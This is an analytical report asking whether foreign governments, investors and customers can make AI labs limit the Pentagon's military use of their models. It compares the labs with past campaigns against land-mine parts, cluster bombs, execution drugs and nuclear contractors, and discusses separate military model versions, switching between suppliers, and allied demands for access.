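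The requirement that the labs accept any lawful use is closer to the pipeline controls in that respect, because a defense secretary imposed it by memorandum and could withdraw it the same way. But in the first four disputes, American companies wanted Washington's permission to sell something that foreigners wanted to buy. Control Data and IBM, for example, both hoped to sell France a computer. The labs already sell to both the Pentagon and Europeans, so a European who wants a lab to limit the Pentagon's use of its models isn't offering that lab a new sale.

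The nearest parallel is the technology companies' campaign against surveillance after 2013, because foreign customers were objecting to what the American government did with American technology. In December 2013, eight large firms, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, publicly called for limits on surveillance, and customers' trust was one of their main arguments. The main law they helped to win, the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records but left Section 702 in place.

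## Past cases in which foreigners objected to a use

Unlike the foreign buyers in those disputes, a European who dislikes how the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models is complaining about what another buyer does with a product. Campaigners have made similar complaints about land mines, cluster bombs, execution drugs, a weapons laboratory and nuclear missiles. In several of these cases the use continued after a company withdrew, though campaigners often treat a withdrawal as the end of the use.

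### Motorola and the land mines

In 1995 a film crew in Cambodia recorded a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese land mine that had a Motorola chip inside. Motorola investigated its exports, and in May 1996 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch told the company that two American mine systems, Volcano and Gator, also contained its parts. That July Motorola promised not to knowingly sell parts for antipersonnel mines. It sent its plants a forty-page manual explaining the policy, according to Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997).

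The group asked 47 American companies to renounce such work. Seventeen did, many using Motorola's wording. Another 17 refused, including General Electric and Lockheed Martin, and 13 did not reply in writing.

Most of the pressure over mine parts came from Americans. The clearest foreign influence was on Dyno Nobel, a Utah explosives maker whose parent company was mostly owned by the Norwegian state. Dyno Nobel at first reserved the right to supply mine parts again. Norwegian journalists then asked their government, which had banned mine production at home, whether it would let an American subsidiary get around the ban. Within days Dyno Nobel ruled out making the parts. No foreign state has such control over an American AI lab.

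The promises cost the companies little money, since Human Rights Watch found that mines did not appear to be a significant part of any company's income. The Pentagon's last large orders ended in late 1996, and it planned no more purchases until at least 2004. Fifteen retired officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, had told President Clinton that antipersonnel mines were "not essential".

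The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to make, stockpile, transfer or use antipersonnel mines. The United States stayed out after the other countries rejected five amendments it proposed, according to the Institute for Policy Studies. It still moved toward the treaty, and in June 2014 it banned its production and purchase of the mines, as Just Security reported. But it kept a stockpile, and on December 2, 2025, Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on using the mines, according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

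In March 2026, images from Iran showed mines from the Gator system near villages. These were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, but Gator also scatters anti-personnel mines. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks whether American forces had used the system. If they did, it was the first major American use of anti-tank mines since 1991, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the Quaker lobbying group FCNL. Gator production ended in 1996, so the mines would have come from old stock, and Motorola's promise could not affect parts it had already sold.

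### Textron and the cluster bomb

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States has not joined, bans these weapons. It has 112 member countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026).

The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions was Textron, a conglomerate that also makes Cessna aircraft. Its sensor-fuzed weapon was supposed to leave no more than 1 percent of its bomblets unexploded.

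European investors began to leave Textron early. Norway's fund announced in January 2009 that it had excluded the company, and the Dutch peace group PAX published yearly lists of the banks and funds that financed cluster-bomb makers. Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* reports that by 2017, 88 financial institutions had adopted policies against such investments and ten countries had outlawed them. But Textron was not short of capital. The campaign's research for 2016 still found 49 institutions with about $12.4 billion invested in the company (Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*).

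The Pentagon had last budgeted money for new cluster munitions in 2007, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, so Textron depended on foreign buyers, but the convention had closed most of Europe to it. Saudi Arabia did buy the weapon. From 2015, researchers in Yemen found that the Saudi-led coalition had dropped it in civilian areas and that it often left more duds than promised. In late May 2016, the White House quietly suspended cluster-bomb transfers to Saudi Arabia. In June, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against writing the suspension into law.

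On August 30, 2016, Textron said that it would stop making the weapon. Its *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to investors, cited "reduced orders" and said that the political environment made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. Mary Wareham (2016), in *Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event*, credited the treaty and years of campaigning, "even if Textron will never admit it". The two accounts are compatible, since campaigners had gathered much of the evidence that made approvals hard to get. But Textron lost its Saudi customer because of a White House decision.

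Textron gave up little revenue. The unit that made the weapon also made other arms and sensors, and it brought in $255 million in 2015, or 1.9 percent of the company's $13.4 billion total, according to Textron's *Form 10-K* (2016).

For about eight years no new supplier replaced it. The eventual replacement came from Israel. The arms company Elbit acquired a new cluster shell, the M999, when it bought the shell's developer in 2018. Investors from countries in the convention objected, and Elbit canceled the shell. The Israeli government had meanwhile set up a state-owned arms company, Tomer, which took over the shell. Tomer has no private investors who could apply the same pressure. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) revealed that the Pentagon had signed a $210 million contract with Tomer in September 2025 to produce the shell.

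The US Army also wants to make the shell at home and has asked for manufacturers that can produce up to 30,000 a year, according to Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025). The campaign helped keep American forces from buying cluster bombs for years, and their last confirmed use of the weapons was a single attack in Yemen in 2009. But starting in 2023, the United States gave Ukraine thousands of older ones from its stocks.

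### Hospira and the execution drugs

In 2010, 34 of the 35 American states that executed prisoners by lethal injection used the anesthetic sodium thiopental, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). Its only American maker, Hospira, had no plant in the United States that could produce it and planned to use one in Italy. Italian authorities said they would not allow exports unless the company could guarantee the drug would not reach execution chambers.

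Hospira gave up thiopental altogether on January 21, 2011, so American hospitals as well as prisons lost their domestic supplier. Fierce Pharma's *Thiopental shortage to linger with Hospira's exit* reported that the company said it could not stop prisons from obtaining the drug and feared that Italy would hold it liable. In *Excellent Decision by Hospira to Cease Production of Sodium Thiopental* (2011), the secretary of Hands Off Cain, an Italian campaign group, said that a clause in the sales contracts limiting the drug to medical use would have been enough.

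Hospira could not separate medical sales from executions because it sold through wholesalers. The Danish company Lundbeck made pentobarbital, another drug that could be used in executions. It also said at first that it could not legally control what prisons did with the drug, according to Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. But in July 2011 Lundbeck started selling pentobarbital through a single distributor that turned away prisons in death-penalty states. So a company could separate the two uses by changing how it sold the drug.

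The states looked for other drugs and suppliers. Oklahoma and Ohio switched to pentobarbital, and Nebraska bought thiopental from India, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Six states got drugs from Dream Pharma, a London business, until Britain banned such sales (ACLU's *Uncle Sam's Drug-Seeking Behavior*). In December 2011 the EU began requiring export licenses for these anesthetics, which let member states refuse sales for executions.

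Missouri gave way to an even stronger European threat. In 2013 it planned to use propofol in an execution. American hospitals bought most of their propofol, a common anesthetic, from Europe. The EU might have restricted exports in response, and doctors warned of shortages in surgery. In October Governor Jay Nixon postponed the execution and ordered the prison service to find another drug. The state believed that Europe might cut off the hospitals' supply, which was much more valuable than the propofol needed for executions. But Missouri executed a prisoner with pentobarbital less than six weeks later.

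Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, closed the last open-market source of execution drugs in May 2016, according to Justice Roundtable's *Pfizer’s Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016). Some states then had small pharmacies mix the drugs to order and kept the suppliers' names secret. Alabama carried out an execution with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

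*Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace* (Gibson and Lain, 2015) argues that European governments deserve more credit than drug companies for the shortage of execution drugs. Those governments had tried for decades to end the American death penalty through international law, and achieved more by withholding the drugs. Eric Berger, a law professor, found that executions had stopped in many states, often because of problems with lethal injection, even though the Supreme Court let states choose almost any method. American executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, partly because juries were passing fewer death sentences, but rose to more than 40 in 2025.

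Some supporters of the death penalty blame the campaigners for forcing states to use worse drugs. Corinna Lain (2026) replies that lethal injection never worked as promised and that prisoners have died slowly from it for five decades, including the years when thiopental was easy to get.

The US government did not punish companies for withholding the drugs. In January 2011, 13 states asked the Justice Department to help them find thiopental, and the department replied that it had none to give them. That March, federal drug agents seized Georgia's supply because of how the state had imported it. Hospira therefore had only a small line of business to weigh against the risk of liability in Italy.

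### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened an AI research center with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The center's announced projects included decision aids for commanders, navigation for large unmanned submarines, and software to recognize and track objects. Korean newspapers described it as part of a race to build autonomous weapons.

On April 4, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, published a letter from more than fifty researchers in about thirty countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president assured them that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Shin Sung-chul, soon gave that assurance and said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons. Walsh called off the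 boycott on April 9.

The signers of the KAIST boycott risked little, so the university had reason to believe they would follow through. They asked for one promise and said they would end the boycott once KAIST made it, which gave KAIST a reason to do so. The South Korean government did not penalize the university for making the promise. The people who canceled ChatGPT in February 2026 had not agreed on a single demand.

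KAIST probably gave up nothing by offering the assurance, if its president was telling the truth about its plans. The center stayed open, and no outsider had a right to inspect it. Hanwha could also do the same research elsewhere.

Hanwha also made cluster munitions, which put off some European investors. In 2020 it moved that work into a separate company and sold its stake, but the business continued. Human Rights Watch still lists South Korea among the countries with evidence of recent production.

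### Two decades without nuclear-weapons shares

Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded seven companies, including Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman, in January 2006 for their work on nuclear weapons. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, said in 2018 that it would sell its holdings in such companies. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, gave other investors a legal standard to cite, though no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined it.

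Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman stayed in the nuclear weapons business. In September 2020 Northrop won a $13.3 billion contract to develop the Sentinel, the next American land-based nuclear missile, and by 2024 the Pentagon put the program's total cost at about $141 billion. Other investors bought the shares the funds sold, as they later bought Storebrand's stake in Palantir. A fund could hurt a company only if enough others joined it to make raising money more expensive, which would have taken far more investors than the European funds that objected.

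European governments didn't support the funds' position with their own purchases. In 2005, Norway's fund barred Lockheed Martin, which makes the Trident nuclear missile, at first over cluster bombs. Norway's air force later bought 52 F-35 jets from the company. Norway also relies on American nuclear weapons for its defense through NATO, so its government didn't want the missiles eliminated. A lab would notice the same contradiction if a European country's pension funds sold Google shares while its army bought Gemini.

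### What the firms did and what happened to the use

| Case | What objectors could take away | Could the firm separate the disputed use? | Could someone else supply it? | Government penalty for giving way | What the firm did | What happened to the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola, mine parts | Reputation | Yes, by refusing orders | Yes, but the Pentagon was finishing its orders | None | Left, like 16 others | American production stopped in 1996; stocks remained, and limits on use fell in 2025 |
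| Textron, cluster bombs | Foreign orders and some investors | Yes, it was one product | Yes, after about eight years | None | Left | New American purchase in 2025 |
| Hospira, thiopental | Production in Italy | Not through wholesalers | Yes, other drugs and sellers | None | Left, which also hurt hospitals | Executions fell, then recovered |
| KAIST, weapons research | Visits and joint research | Yes, by ruling out one kind of weapon | Yes, other Korean laboratories | None | Stayed, with a promise | Not publicly known |
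| Nuclear contractors | Shareholdings of some funds | Not in a way the funds would accept | Only a few other firms | Risk to their main customer's business | Stayed | Continued, with new missiles |

Some uses continued, each for a different reason. American forces still had mines in storage, a state-owned company took over cluster shell production from a private one, and prisons changed their methods.

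A lab that withdrew would leave the military with a stock that stays useful for less time than a mine maker's did. The Pentagon could keep running a model it already had, if the contract allowed it, but the model would fall behind newer ones within months. But a lab is much quicker to replace than Textron, because rivals already sell similar models. The military needed about eight years to contract for a new cluster shell, while it moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models in roughly seven months.

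### Why the Pentagon would fight harder for AI

The labs' Pentagon contracts are small relative to their revenue, just as Textron's bomb and Hospira's anesthetic were minor products for large companies. A contract worth $100 million a year is less than 1 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue and about 2 percent of Anthropic's. If income alone decided the matter, a lab could give up its contracts as easily as Textron gave up the bomb.

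The comparison's more serious weakness is that the Pentagon had little use for the products the companies gave up. Its orders for antipersonnel mines were already ending when companies renounced making them. When Textron stopped making cluster munitions, the Pentagon had not budgeted for new ones in nine years, and the White House was holding up exports of Textron's bomb. Washington had little reason to punish Motorola or Textron, so W was close to zero.

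Hegseth asked Congress in October for $50 billion to expand the military's autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Most of that money would buy drones rather than language models, but the request suggests he would be unreceptive to foreign calls for limits on autonomy. The nuclear contractors are a closer match for the labs in this respect, because Washington also considers their product essential, and they stayed in the business.

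The execution drugs are a partial exception, because the companies refused to supply them even though the states wanted them badly. But the Pentagon could and did threaten Anthropic's other business, while state prison departments could not do the same to drug companies.

Campaigners against mines and cluster bombs also had physical evidence, such as a chip in a mine or a dud in a Yemeni village, which they could photograph and trace to a manufacturer. Leaked information provided a similar link in the case of Microsoft and Unit 8200. A crater in Iran does not show which model, if any, suggested the target, and Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the schoolchildren.

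## Where the views part: separate military versions, replacement suppliers and what allies want

People who disagree about foreign leverage mostly disagree about whether a lab can keep its Pentagon work separate from its foreign business, whether the Pentagon can replace a lab that sets limits, and whether allied governments want limits at all. Each view depends on a different set of answers to these questions. The answers are easier to check than whether Claude helped choose a target in Iran, which outsiders may never learn.

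| View of where leverage lies | Is the military work separate? | Can the Pentagon replace a lab? | What must allied governments want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington decides | Either answer will do | Yes | Access |
| Market access | Not fully | Not if every lab faces the same threat | Limits, enough to pay for them |
| Data-protection law | No, since both versions share a base model | Either, if the rule binds the agencies | Limits on surveillance |
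| Alliances | Either | Either, if the condition binds American forces | Limits |
| Chips and other inputs | No | Either, since a shortage hits every lab | Limits, enough to pay for them |
| Workers, customers and shareholders | No | No | Either |

The table leaves out building models at home because doing so works as protection whatever the answers are. It can influence the labs only if the answers are the ones that would make market access work too.

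Advocates of market pressure have to be right on every question, so the skeptics have the easier case. If the Pentagon can replace any lab, a foreign threat fails even when the lab gives in, and if no ally wants limits, nobody makes the threat.

### Can a lab keep its military work apart?

A lab first trains a base model on an enormous amount of text, which takes months and a great deal of computing power. It then trains that model further to behave in certain ways, including refusing some requests. Finally, it adds filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and puts the result on servers. The lab can change everything after the base model for a single customer at a modest cost.

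The labs and their suppliers have provided separate versions of their models to the American government since at least 2024, when Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network for intelligence agencies that was cut off from the internet. The work took 18 months. The model could read files that analysts gave it but did not learn from them, to keep secrets out of it. In January 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, which agencies run in their own Microsoft cloud. That June Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for American national security customers. These models refuse less often when given classified material, and they are better at reading intelligence documents and at languages important to intelligence work.

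The safeguards are just as easy to change. By February 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. One source told Axios that this hardly mattered there, since people would use the models to make slides a little faster. The May agreements then put the labs' models on the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks, Breaking Defense reported. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is the usual name for the networks above it. European rules about what ChatGPT may say to users have no effect on those networks.

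Separate military versions also limit how much a lab can see of the way its model is used. Axios reported that people close to the talks disagreed about whether Anthropic could monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude closely enough to know that the military was following its policy.

The base model is harder to split into military and civilian versions, partly because of what the Pentagon has asked for. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth asked for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. No lab could meet that deadline with a military model trained from scratch, because it would need a second set of computers and researchers to keep up with its own public model. So the military gets a modified version of the public model.

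How far European rules affect that version depends on how the lab complies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable models, and it can order a lab to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU. Retraining the model would also change the Pentagon's next version, but a new filter for European users would not affect the Pentagon. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, after Washington complained in June, Anthropic got Fable 5 back on the market within three weeks, partly by adding classifiers (small programs that spot and block forbidden requests). That suggests filters are quicker than retraining, so a lab in a hurry will probably use them again.

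A lab's military and commercial work are linked more by staff and reputation than by software. Classified work generally requires cleared American citizens, but the Pentagon's version of Gemini depends partly on DeepMind's researchers in London. Customers don't distinguish between the versions. The people who deleted ChatGPT in February were using a product unconnected to classified networks, and OpenAI rewrote its agreement within three days.

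Foreign defense ministries are calmer about American labs' military work. In May 2025 the German armed forces' IT company chose a version of Google's cloud that has no outside connection and that the company will operate itself. A year later the same armed forces ruled out Palantir. They objected to outsiders having access to the data, and a disconnected copy of Google's software seems to have met that objection, even though Google also serves the Pentagon. Germany chose Google before Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026, so the choice is only moderate evidence that military work does a lab no harm with such buyers.

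On present evidence, foreign rules affect the military version only through the base model, and affect only its safety. A Commission order to fix a model would test this, because the documents labs publish about each new model would show whether the lab had retrained it or filtered it. If a lab retrained its base model to comply and the Pentagon adopted the retrained model a month later, that would show that separate versions don't keep European rules from affecting military models. If a lab instead trained a military model from scratch, the argument that foreign rules reach military versions through a shared base would no longer hold.

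### Does the Pentagon just use another lab?

In February 2026 the Pentagon had no replacement for Claude, the only one of the four labs' models on its classified systems, where it ran through Palantir's software. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported that Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic, described how defense leaders realized the company had become indispensable. This was therefore the case in which substitution was most likely to fail.

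OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting (Scientific American, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Moving the work took longer than the six months Trump's order allowed, which ran out in late August. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work in Maven, the targeting and intelligence system that Palantir runs, had moved "months ago", according to Vincent. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, and that this took over a month longer than planned because Claude was built into so many systems (the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC).

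So the whole replacement took a little over seven months. Michael did not say whether the 90 percent measures users, programs or computing time. He told reporters that the change had "been great", that soldiers using Maven much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that Grok was faster than both. He is a poor witness on how well it went, because the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time.

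In the spring, though, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they did not want to give up Claude, which they thought better than the alternatives (ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*). In September an official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. That comparison is mostly unfair to the new suppliers, because at home the official can build agents and connect the model to an inbox, and the Pentagon's office portal allows neither. The Pentagon has not published what the move cost, and it made the move during a war with Iran, for the sake of two exceptions that it said it had no plans to use.

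The next replacement should be quicker. Michael said it was a mistake to have relied on any single model, and the Pentagon now has agreements with eight companies. If OpenAI refused a contract term, Gemini and Grok would already be on the network.

It is less clear that switching suppliers removed the limits. OpenAI's and Google's agreements mention the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but the wording is weaker and the companies have less power to enforce it. xAI told the Pentagon it accepted all lawful use at any classification level, according to Axios. It was also the only leading lab to enter the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software as a full bidder. OpenAI took part only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection. The labs evidently still set limits, at least on what they will build.

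Pentagon officials speak as if the labs' red lines were gone. In May Michael said that the whole industry agreed to serve the department in the same way, "except for one" (MeriTalk). *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he said the department must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms. If he is right, OpenAI's published limits do not restrict the department. If OpenAI is right that they do, the Pentagon accepted from one lab roughly what it had refused another, and a limit can survive a change of supplier. The contracts that would show which is right are secret.

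There is one exception to the easy replacement of suppliers. According to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, in May, while the ban was in force. MeriTalk described the administration as trying to keep the company's cyber models separate from the wider dispute. Washington kept using a banned supplier when it thought that supplier had something nobody else could offer. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and on September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with its own warnings about hacking ability. A lab that is ahead can perhaps set its terms, but this lead lasted only about five months, less time than the Pentagon took to remove Claude.

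Foreigners would have more leverage, up to a point, if they put pressure on every lab at once. Suppose three labs each have $3 billion a year in foreign sales, a fourth has $1 billion, and each of the four has a $100 million contract with the Pentagon. If all four think there is a 30 percent chance that foreign governments will close their markets to labs that accept a disputed contract term, the expected loss from accepting is $900 million for each of the three and $300 million for the fourth. If all four refused the term together, Washington could not punish them very hard without leaving its own forces short, so suppose the penalty was only $300 million each. Refusing would then cost each lab $400 million, including the lost contract. That is less than the three big exporters expect to lose by accepting, so they should refuse, but it is more than the fourth expects to lose.

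The fourth lab should not, because it would give up $400 million to avoid losing $300 million. If it stays, the Pentagon has a supplier, and Washington can threaten the other three with the $2 billion penalty that Anthropic described in court, so they return to defense work too. All these figures except the $2 billion are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Joint foreign pressure has to be strong enough to move the lab least sensitive to it.

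That lab is probably xAI. Its parent, SpaceX, could lose foreign business, since most subscribers to its Starlink satellite internet service live outside the United States. But SpaceX also launches many of the American military's satellites, so it has far more to fear from Washington than Anthropic did, and some of the governments that might threaten Starlink need it, Ukraine above all. Even if SpaceX joined the others, the Pentagon could run open-weight models without anyone's permission. These would be some months behind the best models, which is a serious drawback for an army but hardly a reason to stop.

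The labs can't easily agree to refuse the Pentagon together, because American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree not to serve a customer, and the Justice Department would be unlikely to overlook such an agreement. A foreign law that applied to every lab selling in Europe would avoid that problem, because each lab would be obeying the law separately. The European controls on execution drugs worked this way, though prisons then found other drugs.

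The US administration already treats its talks with the labs as one negotiation. An official admitted to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three. No foreign government has tried anything similar.

What happens to Anthropic is the best test of these views. If it returned to a classified network with both of its limits still in the contract, the skeptics would have to accept that a good enough model can eventually lead the Pentagon to accept a lab's limits. If a second lab refused a term and lost its work within weeks, foreign pressure on any single lab would look pointless.

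### Restraint or access?

On June 16, 2026, four days after the order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5, the G7 leaders had dinner in Evian-les-Bains, France. Several delegations lobbied Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at the dinner. They discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use the best American models despite the ban, according to The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report.

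The public remarks were also about access. President Macron said he had strongly urged the United States not to keep the technology to itself, and warned that American firms could lose value if they switched access off like a light (Newsday). Chancellor Merz wanted the technology to be available to all countries (The National, 2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe's use of the best models served both sides, and praised American efforts to make AI firms act responsibly (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

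Macron warned Washington that its companies would lose customers. This is the kind of threat that market-access advocates recommend, but he used it to ask for supply. No leader in these accounts asked for limits on what the Pentagon does with the models. The joint statement asked officials to study AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

At lunch the next day, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition to set binding rules for advanced AI. According to the German Marshall Fund, their list covered access to models, chip exports to adversaries, and risks such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, but not limits on military use.

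The talks produced few lasting results. Lutnick withdrew the order two weeks later, but Commerce kept the power to cut off access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out. Reiners judged in October that American controls on the leading models had only tightened since the G7. Allies also get access later than the American government, since an executive order of June 2026 provides for officials in Washington to see powerful new models before any trusted partner does, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

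#### The Ankara summit

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after the order ended. Washington was deciding which members could use models that find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, had been allowed to evaluate Mythos. Drawing on Politico, Stanciuc (2026) predicted in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the official program would barely mention the dispute. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued for access on military grounds, saying that allies can use whatever adversaries can use if the allies move first.

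NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* has one sentence on the subject, in which the allies "are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". It attaches no conditions to the models and does not repeat NATO's principles for responsible use. NATO adopts such texts by consensus, so Spain agreed to it. Four months earlier, Spain had closed its bases and airspace to the war in which such models reportedly picked targets.

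#### Testers and defense ministries

Governments have meanwhile made their own arrangements with the labs. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model in the spring, when Anthropic was still holding back Mythos and had declined an invitation from the European Parliament to discuss it (IAPP, the privacy professionals' association). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release but waited five months for Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. During those five months, 30 members of the European Parliament demanded access, and the Commission's powers under the AI Act came into force.

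The Commission has not said whether this pressure worked. If it did, European law got an American lab to grant access, though the lab had little to lose by agreeing. The access was still partial, because neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, Techzine reported.

The British institute's position also proved conditional. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the British tested them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By October 11 the administration had changed its mind, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. Outsiders can't be sure how firm the reversal is, because the administration has not published its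 framework for new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework rules out sharing new models with foreign governments.

Testing by allies is a form of restraint as well as access. When British testers find that a model helps people build weapons, the lab may fix the base model, which the Pentagon also uses. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone would need in a shared crisis. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain is preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation. But these efforts concern accidents, hackers and terrorists, and don't cover an air force that uses a model as intended.

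Defense ministries want these products for their own use. In September 2025 the British Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud, partly to make sharing secure data with the United States easier. In July 2025 OpenAI and the British government signed a memorandum that named defense and security among the fields where they might use its models. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency bought Google's disconnected cloud for a training and analysis center in Poland. Nothing the parties have published makes these deals conditional on how the same company serves the Pentagon, and the British contract is more useful when British and American military systems work together.

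#### Governments and their publics

Large majorities in several of these countries told Ipsos that they opposed weapons that choose their own targets. DeepMind's staff in London want Google to stop supplying the American military, while the British government is paying Google to connect British forces to that military. Norwegian politicians suspended rules that might have led Norway's fund to sell its shares in Google's parent company over military work.

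A government that seeks access to AI models before asking for limits on their military use isn't necessarily hypocritical. It might want both, and put off asking for limits because access was urgent. A minister whose hospitals and banks face attacks by criminals with good AI models has a duty to get the best defenses, and voters who dislike autonomous weapons would still blame that minister for a closed hospital. The polls also never asked people to choose between access and limits.

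Still, the order in which governments ask matters, because an ally that wants a favor from Lutnick every time a lab releases a model has a strong reason not to annoy him over the Pentagon's contracts. The EU did refuse to give way on its own laws in July, when a Commission spokesperson told Axios that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". But that legislation governs the European market and exempts armies. Constantin points out that a European lab that refused its own army's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, would have no regulator to turn to.

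The United Arab Emirates stated the allied position most plainly. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls on these models instead of having them imposed, and he wanted a say in who gets the technology. There would be reason to reconsider the view that allied governments mainly want a say over access if one of them, offered trusted-partner status, refused to sign without a written limit on what American agencies do to its citizens with the same model, and held out after Washington said no.
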